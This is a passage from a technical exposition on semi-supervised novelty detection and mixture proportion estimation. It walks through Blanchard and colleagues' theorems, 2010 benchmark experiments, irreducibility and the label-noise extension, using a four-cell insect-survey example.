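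### Why rare novelties are expensive

Novelties make up only a fraction π of the mixture, so a change in the miss rate changes the flagged share of the mixture by only π times as much. In the four-cell example at α = 0.5, the best detector flags 58% of the mixture and misses 10% of novelties, while the low-density rule flags 54% and misses 30%. Dividing the 4-point gap in the flagged share by π = 0.2 gives the 20-point gap in the miss rate.

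The term with ε accounts for detectors that exceed the false-alarm allowance. Each extra percentage point of false alarms makes a detector look 1 − π points better in the surrogate problem. At π = 0.05, one excess point can therefore offset 19 points of missed novelties.

This also determines how much data the surveyor needs. Suppose she knows P0 exactly and only has to choose between flagging cells 3 and 4 and flagging cells 1, 2 and 4. She compares the number of stream specimens in cell 3 with the total in cells 1 and 2. For the difference to equal two standard errors, she needs about 2,200 specimens at π = 0.2 and about 38,800 at π = 0.05. Dividing π by four multiplies the required sample size by nearly 18, since that size grows roughly with 1/π².

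Scott and Blanchard noted that π does not affect the rate of convergence, meaning the power of the sample size at which the excess shrinks. They also noted that a small π makes the problem harder in practice and that no method can avoid this. The second point matters more for a survey in which a few insects in a hundred are new.

### Theorem 2: a guarantee from finite samples

Any guarantee for Neyman–Pearson classification now yields one for novelty detection. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate this with constrained empirical risk minimization. The learner starts with a set of detectors of VC dimension d, keeps those that flag at most a share α + τ of the clean sample, and picks the one that flags the most unlabeled points. Apart from the tolerance τ, this is the 2002 rule of Liu, Lee and colleagues with recall set to 1 − α.

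The tolerance keeps the best detector in the running. Since f* has a false alarm rate of exactly α, it will often flag slightly more than a share α of a particular clean sample, and a strict limit would then discard it. For a sample of size k, let

ε_k = √((d ln k + ln(1/δ))/k).

Theorem 2 states that there are constants c and c′ for which, with τ = cε_m, the chosen detector satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

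R0(f) − α ≤ c′ε_m,

R1(f) − R1* ≤ c′(ε_m + ε_n)/π.

The published theorem has n in place of m in the tolerance and in the first bound. This looks like a slip, because the learner measures false alarms on the m clean points.

The proof uses a result for two labeled samples from Scott and Nowak's *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (2005). With high probability, the observed error rates of all detectors in the set are close to their true error rates. The best detector f* then meets the relaxed limit, so the learner could have chosen it, and the detector it does choose classifies no more unlabeled points as nominal than f* does. The chosen detector's excess error in the surrogate problem is therefore of order ε_n, and Theorem 1 converts this into an excess miss rate.

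Theorem 2 establishes consistency within the chosen set, which the 2002 bounds did not. If the learner moves to richer sets as its samples grow, the method is universally consistent, meaning its miss rate approaches the lowest possible one at level α for every P0 and P1. The full title of the 2009 paper ends with "Unlabeled data definitely help". In ordinary two-class learning, by contrast, a learner with labeled examples of both classes does not need unlabeled data for consistency, and such data usually improve the bounds slightly at best.

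With d = 4, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 specimens in each sample, ε_m and ε_n are both about 0.063. At π = 0.2, the bound on the excess miss rate is 0.63 times an unspecified constant. With a million specimens in each sample, the bound is still 0.076 times that constant. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be too loose for practical use and that the minimization is computationally infeasible.

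Theorem 2 also bounds the loss of precision, which is at most

c′(ε_m + ε_n)/PX(f* = 1).

The denominator is the share of the mixture that the best detector flags. It is at least (1 − π)α, so it does not vanish when novelties are rare, but precision becomes small. At π = 0.01, the detector for cells 3 and 4 flags about half of the mixture, and fewer than 2% of the flagged specimens are novelties. A precision estimate that is off by a few percentage points is then of little use to the surveyor.

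### Why the detector needs neither π nor irreducibility

The algorithm computes the ranking and the threshold from two samples, an allowance α, and a tolerance. The proportion π appears only in the analysis, where it determines how good the guarantee is.

Irreducibility is unnecessary for finding the best detector, for a related reason. The four-cell mixture can also be described with π equal to 0.4 and a novelty distribution of (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), an equal blend of the original P1 and P0. Both descriptions produce the same data. In the second, the likelihood ratios are 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and infinity, which put the cells in the same order as before. The surveyor should therefore flag cells 3 and 4 under either description, but she cannot know the detection rate, because it depends on which description is true.

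### When the stream contains no novelties

The reduction fails when π = 0, because the unlabeled sample then also comes from P0 and the learner is trying to separate two samples from the same distribution. Any difference it finds is due to chance, so its ranking is no better than random. A surveyor cannot rule out this case in advance, because an unpolluted, well-studied stream may contain no unknown species.

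The natural fallback is the low-density rule, which assumes that novelties are uniformly distributed. The hybrid method adds to the unlabeled sample a small share p_n of artificial points, spread uniformly over a region known to contain the ordinary data. If the unlabeled data contain no real novelties, the artificial points are the only novelties to detect, and the learner recovers the low-density rule. If real novelties are present, they outnumber the artificial points once p_n is small enough.

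In the four-cell example, suppose an artificial point falls in each cell with probability 0.25. When π = 0, adding any share of artificial points makes the ratios rank the cells in low-density order, 4, 1, 2, 3. When π = 0.2, the ratios keep the correct order, 4, 3, 2, 1, as long as the artificial share is below about 14%. At π = 0.05, the limit is about 4%. Since the surveyor does not know π, she cannot choose a fixed share that is safe in every stream, and the method lets p_n shrink as the sample grows.

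Theorem 3 describes the trade-off. Let L2 be the excess miss rate for uniformly distributed novelties, and let L̃X be the excess loss in the surrogate problem with the artificial points included. For a detector with R0(f) ≤ α + ε, the bounds are

L2(f) ≤ [L̃X(f) + (1 − p_n)ε] / p_n if π = 0,

L1(f) ≤ [L̃X(f) + (1 − π)(1 − p_n)ε + p_n] / [π(1 − p_n)] if π > 0.

The first is Theorem 1 again, with the artificial points as the only novelties and p_n as their proportion. The p_n in the numerator of the second covers the worst case, in which the learner detects artificial novelties instead of real ones.

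The first bound is tighter when p_n shrinks slowly, and the second is tighter when it shrinks fast. If the estimation errors fall as n^(−1/2), setting p_n = n^(−1/4) makes both bounds fall as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Covering both cases therefore gives a slower rate than the plain reduction, whose bound falls as n^(−1/2) whenever novelties are present. The artificial points can also come from a non-uniform distribution, such as one based on a surveyor's idea of what unknown species look like.

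### The experiments of 2010

Blanchard and colleagues took 18 benchmark data sets for two-class classification, with 2 to 300 measurements per record. In each, they treated one class as nominal and discarded the training examples of the other. They thinned half of the test data to a chosen π to form the unlabeled sample, and evaluated the detectors on the other half. They repeated this over 100 random partitions of 16 data sets and 20 partitions of the other two.

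The experiments used kernel density estimates rather than the algorithm of Theorem 2. These estimates place a small bell curve on each data point and add the curves up. The semi-supervised detector ranked points by the estimated ratio of unlabeled to nominal density, and the low-density detector ranked them by the estimated nominal density alone. A one-class support vector machine, a standard alternative for learning from clean data, performed much like the low-density detector in several settings.

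They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate. This area equals the probability that the detector ranks a random novelty above a random nominal point, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows six of the data sets. The low-density detector uses no unlabeled data, so its result is the same for every π.

| Data set | Measurements | Low-density | Semi-supervised, π = 0.5 | Semi-supervised, π = 0.2 | Semi-supervised, π = 0.1 |
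|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 |
| web | 300 | 0.462 | 0.778 | 0.616 | 0.554 |

On splice, ionosphere and web, the low-density detector did worse than random guessing because it tended to rank novelties as more typical of ordinary data than the ordinary points. Reversing its ranking would have helped, but there is no way to tell that from clean data alone. The semi-supervised detector raised the area under the ROC curve on splice from 0.415 to 0.935 at π = 0.5. The gains were generally larger on data sets with many features, and the paper suggests that the assumption of uniformly distributed novelties breaks down as the number of features grows.

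The advantage depended heavily on π. The semi-supervised detector beat the low-density one on 14 of the 18 data sets at π = 0.5, but on only 8 at π = 0.2 and 7 at π = 0.1. Some of the samples were tiny. In the heart data set, the unlabeled half held 50 records before thinning, so a novelty share of 10% left about three novelties.

The next table gives each method's average rank across the 18 data sets, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Each percentage is the number of artificial uniform points relative to the size of the unlabeled sample.

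| π | Low-density | Semi-supervised | Hybrid, 100% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.28 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 3.11 |

Two average ranks had to differ by more than 1.30 to count as significantly different. By this standard, the semi-supervised detector was significantly better than the low-density one at π = 0.5 and significantly worse at π = 0, where its area stayed between 0.43 and 0.59 on every data set. At the two values of π in between, it had the worst average rank of all five methods, though it was not significantly worse than the low-density detector. A hybrid ranked first at both. On waveform at π = 0.2, the hybrid with 10% artificial points reached an area of 0.901, compared with 0.839 without them and 0.761 for the low-density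 detector.

A second set of experiments used the whole test set both as the unlabeled sample and for evaluation. At π = 0.5, the semi-supervised detector had an average rank of 1.44, compared with 4.44 for the low-density detector. It had twice as many unlabeled points as in the first set of experiments, which the authors think probably explains the improvement.

These results support the theory when novelties are plentiful, but they also show that its asymptotic optimality does little to ensure good detection with only a few dozen unlabeled records. The benchmarks were small, and the density estimates work poorly with hundreds of measurements per record. The area under the curve also averages over all false alarm rates, whereas the theorems concern the miss rate at one chosen false alarm rate α.

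### Which rates are achievable

Theorem 2 gives an upper bound of order 1/√n, and for years nobody had shown whether a better learner could improve on it. Kalan and Kpotufe knew of no matching lower bound for this 2010 result or for several other upper bounds they list. They gave a lower bound for learners with labeled novelties, and found that the achievable rate depends on a simple geometric property of the set of detectors.

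A set of detectors separates three points if it contains two detectors that both pass some point, while each flags a point that the other passes. For example, a set has this property if some of its detectors flag the longest insects and others flag the shortest. To choose between the two ends, the surveyor has to compare how many novelties lie at each, and the error in this comparison shrinks only as 1/√N with N labeled novelties. The worst-case rate of √(d/N) applies to every set that separates three points, including some with a VC dimension of only 1 or 2.

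Detectors that flag every insect above some length do not separate three points, because for any two such detectors, the region of one contains the region of the other. The larger region never misses more novelties. If the surveyor knows P0 and the lengths vary continuously, she can lower the threshold until the false positive rate reaches α, without any data on novelties. In some discrete cases, no largest permitted region exists. The learner then has to find out whether the extra part of a larger region contains any novelties. A single observation can settle this, and the excess falls as d/N.

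These upper bounds carry over to unlabeled data through Theorem 1, with PX in place of P1 and a division by π. But if P0 is unknown, the term in ε remains and shrinks only as the clean sample grows, so a fast rate in the unlabeled sample is of little use when the clean sample is small.

A lower bound carries over too. Anyone with N labeled novelties and full knowledge of P0 can mix in simulated ordinary specimens to produce an unlabeled sample of about N/π. Learning from n unlabeled specimens therefore can't be easier than learning from πn labeled novelties, so for sets that separate three points the worst-case excess is at least of order √(d/(πn)). The upper bound in Theorem 2 is of order √(d/n)/π, which is larger by a factor of 1/√π. The earlier choice between two detectors suggests that some of this loss is real. At π = 0.2, the surveyor needed 2,200 stream specimens, including about 440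 novelties, to get the same two standard errors that 36 labeled novelties would have given, because ordinary specimens in the same cells add noise that labels would remove.

The detectors in the 2010 experiments relied on estimated densities. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) analyzed detectors of this type that threshold an estimated density ratio. As Kalan and Kpotufe explain, the worst-case rates for smooth densities become exponentially slower as the number of measurements per observation grows. Rates better than 1/√n are possible when few observations have a ratio close to the threshold, because small errors in the estimate then change few classifications.

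### Keeping the false alarm rate below its limit

Under Theorem 2, the false alarm rate can slightly exceed α. A surveyor with a fixed budget for checking alarms may want to keep the rate below α, and the obvious way is to require a slightly lower rate on the clean sample. Rigollet and Tong proved that this is necessary to keep the true rate below α with high probability, but that the excess miss rate may then not shrink to zero, however much data the learner has.

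The four cells show how this happens. With α = 0.5, the best detector flags cells 3 and 4 and has a false alarm rate of exactly 0.5. If the surveyor lowers the limit to 0.499, this detector is no longer allowed. Without randomization, the best remaining choice is to flag cells 2 and 4, which catches 70% of the novelties instead of 90%. The loss is the same even if she lowers the limit by a smaller amount. If she may flag cell 3 at random, the loss is only 0.06 percentage points and disappears as the limit approaches α.

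According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), a good method should keep its false alarm rate at or below α, and its excess miss rate should shrink at an explicit rate. Rigollet and Tong achieved both by replacing the count of errors with a convex loss, a smooth penalty that is easier to minimize, but their guarantee applies to that penalty rather than to the miss rate itself.

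Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, shows that the usual relaxed rule fails to keep the false alarm rate at the desired level, even on average. As in ordinary classification, a learner that searches many detectors tends to choose one whose errors are low by chance in its own sample, so the false alarm rate is higher on new data. Huang proposes corrected procedures that control the rate either on average or with high probability. No classifier that converges to the optimal one can be certain to meet the limit in a finite sample.

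All of these results assume that the learner's samples come from the distributions on which it will be used. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) studies a learner that has data from both an earlier source and the current one, where the nominal and novelty distributions may both have changed. If some detectors perform well on both datasets, the learner picks one of them. Its excess miss rate is then at most a small multiple of the sampling error in the current data, and the older data can reduce it further if the two sources are similar enough.

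## 2010–2013: Why the share of novelties cannot be known without irreducibility

The same detector is best for the four-cell stream whether novelties make up 20% or 40% of the specimens, but its detection rate differs between the two cases. Blanchard and colleagues showed that it is impossible to tell which of two such shares is correct, even with unlimited data. They also gave a condition on P1 that makes π identifiable, meaning that P0 and PX together determine it, and worked out what a learner can then conclude from finite samples.

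### Many shares fit the same data

Suppose the surveyor has so many specimens that she knows P0 and PX exactly. Starting from one description of the mixture, she can relabel any part γ of the stream from ordinary to novel, up to the whole ordinary share 1 − π:

PX = (1 − π − γ)P0 + (π + γ)P1′, where P1′ = (πP1 + γP0)/(π + γ).

With π = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, this gives the alternative description of the four cells, in which P1′ is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3). Cell 3, for instance, still contains 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46 of the mixture. With γ = 0.8, every specimen is a novelty and the novelty distribution is PX itself.

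The table shows what three of these descriptions imply for the detector that flags cells 3 and 4, in a sample of 2,000 stream specimens.

| | π = 0.2 | π = 0.4 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty distribution | (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.16, 0.26, 0.46, 0.12) |
| Novelties in the sample | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Novelties missed | 40 | 240 | 840 |
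| Precision | 31% | 48% | 100% |

If π is 0.4, half of the novelties have the same mix of body types as the known insects. Comparing the two samples cannot separate these novelties from ordinary specimens, so the surveyor would need outside information, such as a taxonomist's identification. As π rises, the detection rate falls and precision increases. Assuming a small π therefore gives a cautious estimate of precision but an optimistic estimate of the detection rate.

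She can at least rule out shares below 0.2. If π were 0.1, for example, ordinary insects in cell 1 would alone make up 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the stream, but the whole cell contains only 16%.

### Irreducibility and the smallest possible share

Blanchard and colleagues proposed to define the share of novelties as the smallest one that can explain the difference between P0 and PX:

π* = min{α in [0, 1] : PX = (1 − α)P0 + αQ for some distribution Q}.

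The corresponding condition on the novelties is irreducibility. P1 is irreducible with respect to P0 if there is no probability distribution Q and γ > 0 such that P1 = (1 − γ)Q + γP0. By their Proposition 5, if PX differs from P0, there is exactly one way to write PX as a mixture of P0 and a novelty distribution that is irreducible with respect to P0, and the share of novelties in that mixture is π*. If PX equals P0, π* is zero.

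The proof uses the ratio hX/h0. Let a be its essential infimum under P0, the largest number that the ratio never falls below, except on a set that ordinary data reach with probability zero. In the four-cell example, a is the smallest ratio, 0.8 in cell 1. The average of the ratio under P0 is at most 1, so a is at most 1 as well, and it equals 1 only if PX = P0. In every other case, subtracting aP0 from PX leaves no negative probabilities, and rescaling the remainder gives a distribution:

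P1* = (PX − aP0)/(1 − a).

This is a valid description of the mixture with a novelty share of 1 − a. P1* accounts for all of the mixture in regions without ordinary data, such as cell 4.

No description can have a smaller share. If P0 has weight 1 − α in the mixture, then PX(A) is at least (1 − α)P0(A) for every region A. Some regions have a ratio PX(A)/P0(A) as close to a as we like, so 1 − α cannot exceed a. Hence π* = 1 − a. The distribution P1* is irreducible, because if it contained any portion of P0, moving that portion to the nominal side would reduce the share below its minimum. For any larger share α, the novelty distribution has to be

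Q = (1 − π*/α)P0 + (π*/α)P1*,

which contains P0. So only the description with share π* has irreducible novelties.

Substituting the mixture formula into the ratio connects π* to the true share:

π* = 1 − ess inf(hX/h0) = π · (1 − ess inf(h1/h0)).

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) derives the same relation for the nominal weight. The relation implies that P1 is irreducible exactly when the essential infimum of h1/h0 is zero, and that π* then equals π. For the novelty distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), the smallest value of h1/h0 is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so a true share of 0.4 gives π* = 0.2.

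Zhu and colleagues also express the condition through the probability that a specimen with given features is ordinary. The highest value this probability approaches is (1 − π)/(1 − π*), which equals 1 exactly when P1 is irreducible, provided the stream contains some ordinary insects. In the four-cell example, where π = 0.4, the highest value is only 0.6/0.8 = 75%, in cell 1. Elkan and Noto's estimate from the largest classifier output required some points to be certainly ordinary. Irreducibility is slightly weaker because the probability only has to come arbitrarily close to 1.

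Estimating π therefore depends on having a region with ordinary data and almost no novelties. Every specimen in cell 4 is a novelty, which makes detection easier but does not determine how many novelties are in the other cells. The novelty distributions (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) both include novelties in cell 4, but only the first is irreducible, because it has none in cell 1.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) point out in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that π* is the separation distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that probabilists use to study Markov chains. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. In the four-cell example, the distance of PX from P0 is 0.2, but the distance of P0 from PX is 1, because P0 gives cell 4 no probability.

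### Two Gaussian examples

Two distributions can cover the same range and still satisfy the condition. Let the nominal distribution be N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the novelties follow N(2, 1). Both densities are positive everywhere, and their ratio is

h1(x)/h0(x) = e^(2x − 2).

At x = −2 the ratio is 0.0025, and it approaches zero as x decreases. The essential infimum is therefore zero, so the novelties are irreducible and π* = π, even though no measurement proves that a specimen is ordinary.

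Now let the novelties have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The ratio becomes

h1(x)/h0(x) = ½ · e^(3x²/8),

which has its minimum of 0.5 at x = 0. Half of the novelty distribution is therefore a copy of P0, and π* = π/2. With π = 0.2 and unlimited data, a surveyor who assumes irreducibility will conclude that 10% of the stream is novel.

She will also overstate her detection rate. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detector flags measurements more than 1.96 from zero, which is about 10.5% of the mixture, and catches 33% of the novelties. Using π = 0.1 in the formula for the detection rate gives (0.105 − 0.045)/0.1, or about 60%. Underestimating π always inflates the estimated detection rate of a detector that flags a larger share of the mixture than of the clean data, because it attributes the excess flags to too few novelties.

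More generally, if the novelties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are irreducible with respect to N(0, 1) when σ is below 1, or when σ = 1 and μ is not zero. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, state the condition correctly for distinct means: the nominal variance must be no smaller than the novelty variance. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues have the variances the wrong way round in one sentence, although their worked example is right. If σ is above 1, the smallest ratio is

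(1/σ) · e^(−μ²/(2(σ² − 1))).

This number is always positive, but it shrinks quickly as the means move apart. With σ = 2 and μ = 4, it is about 0.035, so a true share of 20% gives π* = 19.3%, and wrongly assuming irreducibility causes only a small error.

### A lower bound from any detector

The learner doesn't have the densities, so Blanchard and colleagues related π to the error rates of detectors. A detector f passes a share RX(f) of the mixture and a share 1 − R0(f) of the ordinary data. The ordinary insects it passes make up (1 − π)(1 − R0(f)) of the mixture, which cannot be more than everything it passes. So for any detector with a false alarm rate below 1,

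π ≥ 1 − RX(f)/(1 − R0(f)).

This is the first part of their Theorem 6, and it does not require irreducibility. The right side equals π · [1 − R1(f)/(1 − R0(f))], so the bound is close to π when the detector passes novelties much less often than it passes ordinary data.

| Cells flagged | False alarm rate R0 | Share of mixture passed, RX | Lower bound on π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
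| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The detector in the last row gives the exact share because it passes only cell 1, where there are no novelties. It would still be a poor choice for a survey, since it flags four fifths of the ordinary insects. If P1 is irreducible, there are always detectors whose bounds come arbitrarily close to the exact share. For any ε above zero, some region A has P0(A) > 0 and P1(A) ≤ εP0(A), and a detector that flags everything outside A gives a bound of at least π(1 − ε). The best bound over all detectors is therefore exactly π, which is the rest of Theorem 6.

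In the Gaussian example with N(2, 1) and π = 0.2, a detector that flags every positive measurement gives a lower bound of 0.191 on π. Lowering the detector's threshold from 0 to −1 raises the bound to 0.198.

The bound also has a geometric meaning on the ROC curve for telling PX from P0, which plots the flagged share of the mixture against the false alarm rate. The best detectors for the four cells give the points (0, 0.12), (0.5, 0.58) and (0.8, 0.84), and flagging everything gives (1, 1). The fraction RX/(1 − R0) is the slope of the line from a detector's point to the corner (1, 1). For the first three points, the slopes are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.80, and the last is also the slope of the curve where it reaches the corner. In general, 1 − π* is the slope of the optimal curve at its right end. A surveyor who wants few false alarms works near the left end, so a detector tuned for her survey usually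 estimates π poorly.

### A lower bound from finite samples

With finite samples, the surveyor has to allow for chance. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the flagged share in a sample of size n is within ε_n of the true share for every detector in the set at once. Theorem 7 then replaces each quantity in the bound by its least favorable value:

π̂⁻ = 1 − min over f of [R̂X(f) + ε_n] / [1 − R̂0(f) − ε_m].

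Here R̂X and R̂0 are the shares in the two samples, and detectors whose denominator is not positive give no information. For any P0, P1 and π, π̂⁻ is no larger than π with probability at least (1 − δ)². If P1 is not irreducible, π̂⁻ is still a lower bound for π*, and so for π.

The minimum is a compromise, because detectors near the right end of the ROC curve have the least bias but pass so few clean specimens that the error terms dominate the fraction. For the sixteen possible detectors on four cells, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε_n = √(ln(32/δ)/(2n)). The next table uses δ = 0.025, for an overall confidence of 95%, and assumes that both samples have the same size and that their observed shares equal the true ones.

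| Specimens in each sample | Flag cell 4 | Flag cells 3 and 4 | Flag cells 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0% | none | none |
| 10,000 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 10.9% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

The true share is 20%. At 10,000 specimens, the detector that would give the exact answer with unlimited data gives almost nothing, and it becomes the best choice only in the last two rows. For a set of detectors with VC dimension d, Blanchard and colleagues use the more general margin

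ε_n = 3√((d ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ))/n).

With d = 4, even a million specimens in each sample would then guarantee a share of only about 7.5%.

Theorem 8 turns the lower bound into an estimate that converges to π* for every P0 and PX. The learner uses a sequence of increasingly rich sets of detectors that can together approximate any detector. It computes the bound for each set, allowing the k-th set a failure probability of δ/k², and takes the largest result. The sum of 1/k² is finite, so the total failure probability is at most a small multiple of δ. The estimate rarely exceeds π* because it is a lower confidence bound. It does not stay far below π* because some set contains a detector that passes almost only ordinary data, and the margins for that set shrink as the samples grow.

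The original statement, with δ = 1/(mn)², is that convergence occurs with probability one whenever both sample sizes go to infinity. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues corrected this by also requiring the logarithm of the larger sample size to become negligible compared with the smaller sample size. This condition is needed because the margin for the clean sample contains the term ln(mn)/m, which does not vanish if n grows exponentially with m. Convergence in probability, which only requires large errors to become increasingly unlikely, holds without the condition once the proof is adapted.

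### Testing whether there are any novelties

A surveyor may first want to know whether a stream contains any unknown species. She can conclude that it does if π̂⁻ is above zero. Blanchard and colleagues give the confidence in this conclusion as 1 − δ in Corollary 11, but Theorem 7 supports only (1 − δ)², or roughly 1 − 2δ.

The estimate π̂⁻ is above 0 exactly when some detector's flagged share is larger in the stream than in the clean sample by more than ε_n + ε_m. In the four-cell example, the cell 4 detector has the largest difference, 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for the detector that flags cells 3 and 4. Both margins therefore have to be below 0.06, which takes about 1,000 specimens in each sample. The best detector for a survey at α = 0.5 is again not the best one for getting π̂⁻ above 0.

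Since π* is zero only when PX = P0, this is also a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. The test works with any set of detectors that has a uniform error margin, and the data can have any number of measurements. The surveyor can also test whether π exceeds some other value, such as the share of unknown species at which a collection needs revision, by checking whether π̂⁻ is above that value.

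A negative result is much less informative. The novelties may be too few, or too similar to ordinary insects, for the available samples.

### Why no general upper bound exists

Without irreducibility, even unlimited data cannot give an upper bound below 1, since π = 1 always fits. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, with finite samples, irreducibility isn't enough to guarantee a non-trivial distribution-free upper confidence bound either. A distribution-free upper confidence bound is a number π̂⁺, computed from the two samples, that is at least π with probability 1 − δ for every P0, every irreducible P1 and every π. Always answering 1 satisfies this definition, so a bound is called non-trivial if, in at least one setting with π < 1, it falls below 1 with probability greater than δ.

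The nominal distribution in that setting must also be weakly diffuse, meaning that it has regions of positive but arbitrarily small probability. Every continuous distribution has this property. By Theorem 9, no distribution-free, non-trivial upper bound exists.

To prove it, suppose such a bound exists, and consider a stream with π < 1 where the bound falls below 1 with probability greater than δ. Some region D has positive nominal probability but contains only a tiny share γ of PX, because a weakly diffuse P0 gives positive probability to infinitely many separate regions and the mixture cannot put a sizable share in all of them. Now consider a second stream, with the same clean collection, in which every insect is novel and the insects follow PX except that none fall in D. These novelties are irreducible because D contains ordinary data and no novelties.

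With probability (1 − γ)^n, all n specimens from the original stream fall outside D, and in that case they have exactly the same distribution as n specimens from the all-novel stream. If γ is small enough, π̂⁺ therefore also falls below 1 with probability greater than δ in the all-novel stream. Since π = 1 in that stream, the bound fails with probability greater than the allowed δ.

For example, suppose one stream insect in a billion has form D. A surveyor who collects 10,000 specimens from the original stream has about one chance in 100,000 of finding one with that form. If she doesn't find one, she has no evidence against the possibility that every insect in the stream belongs to an unknown species that closely resembles the whole mixture.

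The published proof removes D only from the ordinary part of the mixture. It then relies on a mixture of two irreducible distributions being irreducible, which is not always true. In the four-cell example, a novelty distribution that is zero only in cell 1 and another that is zero only in cell 2 are both irreducible. Mixing them gives positive probability to every cell where ordinary insects occur, so the result contains some of P0. Removing D from the whole mixture avoids the problem, and the theorem still holds.

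Theorem 9 rules out any general procedure that certifies a stream as free of novelties, or as containing at most 10% of them. Upper bounds are still possible under stronger assumptions, and Blanchard and colleagues note that one is possible when there are only finitely many possible observations. In the four-cell example, irreducible novelties must be absent from some cell i where ordinary insects occur, so PX(i)/P0(i) equals 1 − π in that cell. The surveyor does not know which cell this is, but 1 − π cannot be below the smallest of the four ratios. With 10,000 specimens in each sample and the same margins as before, she can conclude that π is at most 36%. Together with the lower bound, this gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 36%.

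That calculation needs enough specimens in every cell. If she adds a fifth body type that appears in neither sample, its ratio could be anything, including zero, and the upper bound returns to 100%. With continuous data, the samples always miss some regions.

### Why no universal rate exists

Corollary 10 gives a lower bound on the error in estimating π. For any fixed sample sizes m and n, any estimator π̂ and any power p > 0, there are distributions for which the average of |π̂ − π|^p is at least about 2^(−p)/3. This bound does not depend on m or n. For p = 1, the worst-case average error is at least about one sixth, or nearly 17 percentage points.

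The proof turns an accurate estimator into an upper bound. If the average error were at most e for all distributions, then by Markov's inequality, the estimate would be too low by more than e/δ with probability at most δ. Adding e/δ to the estimate would therefore give a distribution-free upper confidence bound. Take δ = 1/3 and a stream without novelties. If e were less than one sixth, the bound would be well below 1 at least half the time. It would then be non-trivial, which contradicts Theorem 9.

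The argument with the two streams gives an even larger constant for p = 1. Suppose the original stream contains no novelties, so π = 0, and the other is all novel and differs only in lacking an extremely rare form. Samples from the two streams are almost always indistinguishable, but the true shares are 0 and 1. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least one half on average in one of the streams, apart from a negligible correction. By this worst-case standard, no method is better than answering 50% without looking at the specimens.

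This is compatible with Theorem 8. The estimate converges for any fixed pair of distributions, but the sample size needed for accuracy depends on the pair and has no upper bound across pairs. In the all-novel stream, the estimate stays wrong until the clean sample contains enough of the one-in-a-billion form, which would take billions of specimens. Corollary 10 therefore rules out a universal rate of convergence, so no table of sample sizes can guarantee a given accuracy for all distributions. A rate requires further assumptions, such as a region of known minimum probability where novelties never occur.

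### From "proper novelty distribution" to "irreducible"

In 2010, Blanchard and colleagues called an irreducible P1 a "proper novelty distribution". They noted that this concept generalized the notion of purity that Genovese and Wasserman introduced in 2004 for multiple testing. The term "irreducible" replaced the earlier name in 2013, in a conference paper on label noise that Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues later expanded.

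The label-noise problem is harder because neither sample is clean. One application is a detector that records both neutrons and gamma rays. Fission produces both, so physicists cannot collect a pure sample of neutron pulses even in a laboratory. The two observed distributions are then

(1 − π0)P0 + π0P1 and (1 − π1)P1 + π1P0,

with both contamination shares unknown. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues proved that the data determine both shares and both distributions if π0 + π1 is below 1 and P0 and P1 are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither contains a portion of the other. The stream survey is the special case where π0 is known to be zero. Only P1 then has to be irreducible.

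They call the mutually irreducible solution maximal denoising because it attributes as much of the data as possible to contamination and makes the two underlying distributions as different as possible. In the stream survey, PX − P0 = π(P1 − P0), so halving π doubles the difference between P1 and P0. The total variation between P1 and P0, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one region, is 0.6 for the description with π = 0.2 and 0.3 for the one with π = 0.4.

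They also argue that mutual irreducibility is the only reasonable general convention. A rule that takes two contaminated distributions and returns the contamination shares and the pure distributions must always return the mutually irreducible solution if it meets four conditions. It must work for any two different distributions, treat the two classes alike, and return shares that vary continuously with the true ones. If it accepts a pair of distributions as pure, it must also still recover that pair after they are mixed slightly.

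This is a good argument for using π* when nothing is known about the novelties, but it does not show that actual novelties are irreducible. As the paper acknowledges, a rule designed only for Gaussian distributions could consistently return a different answer, because it does not have to work for all distributions. For the Gaussian novelties with standard deviation 2, a learner who knew that both distributions were Gaussian could recover the true π, while the general rule would return half of it.

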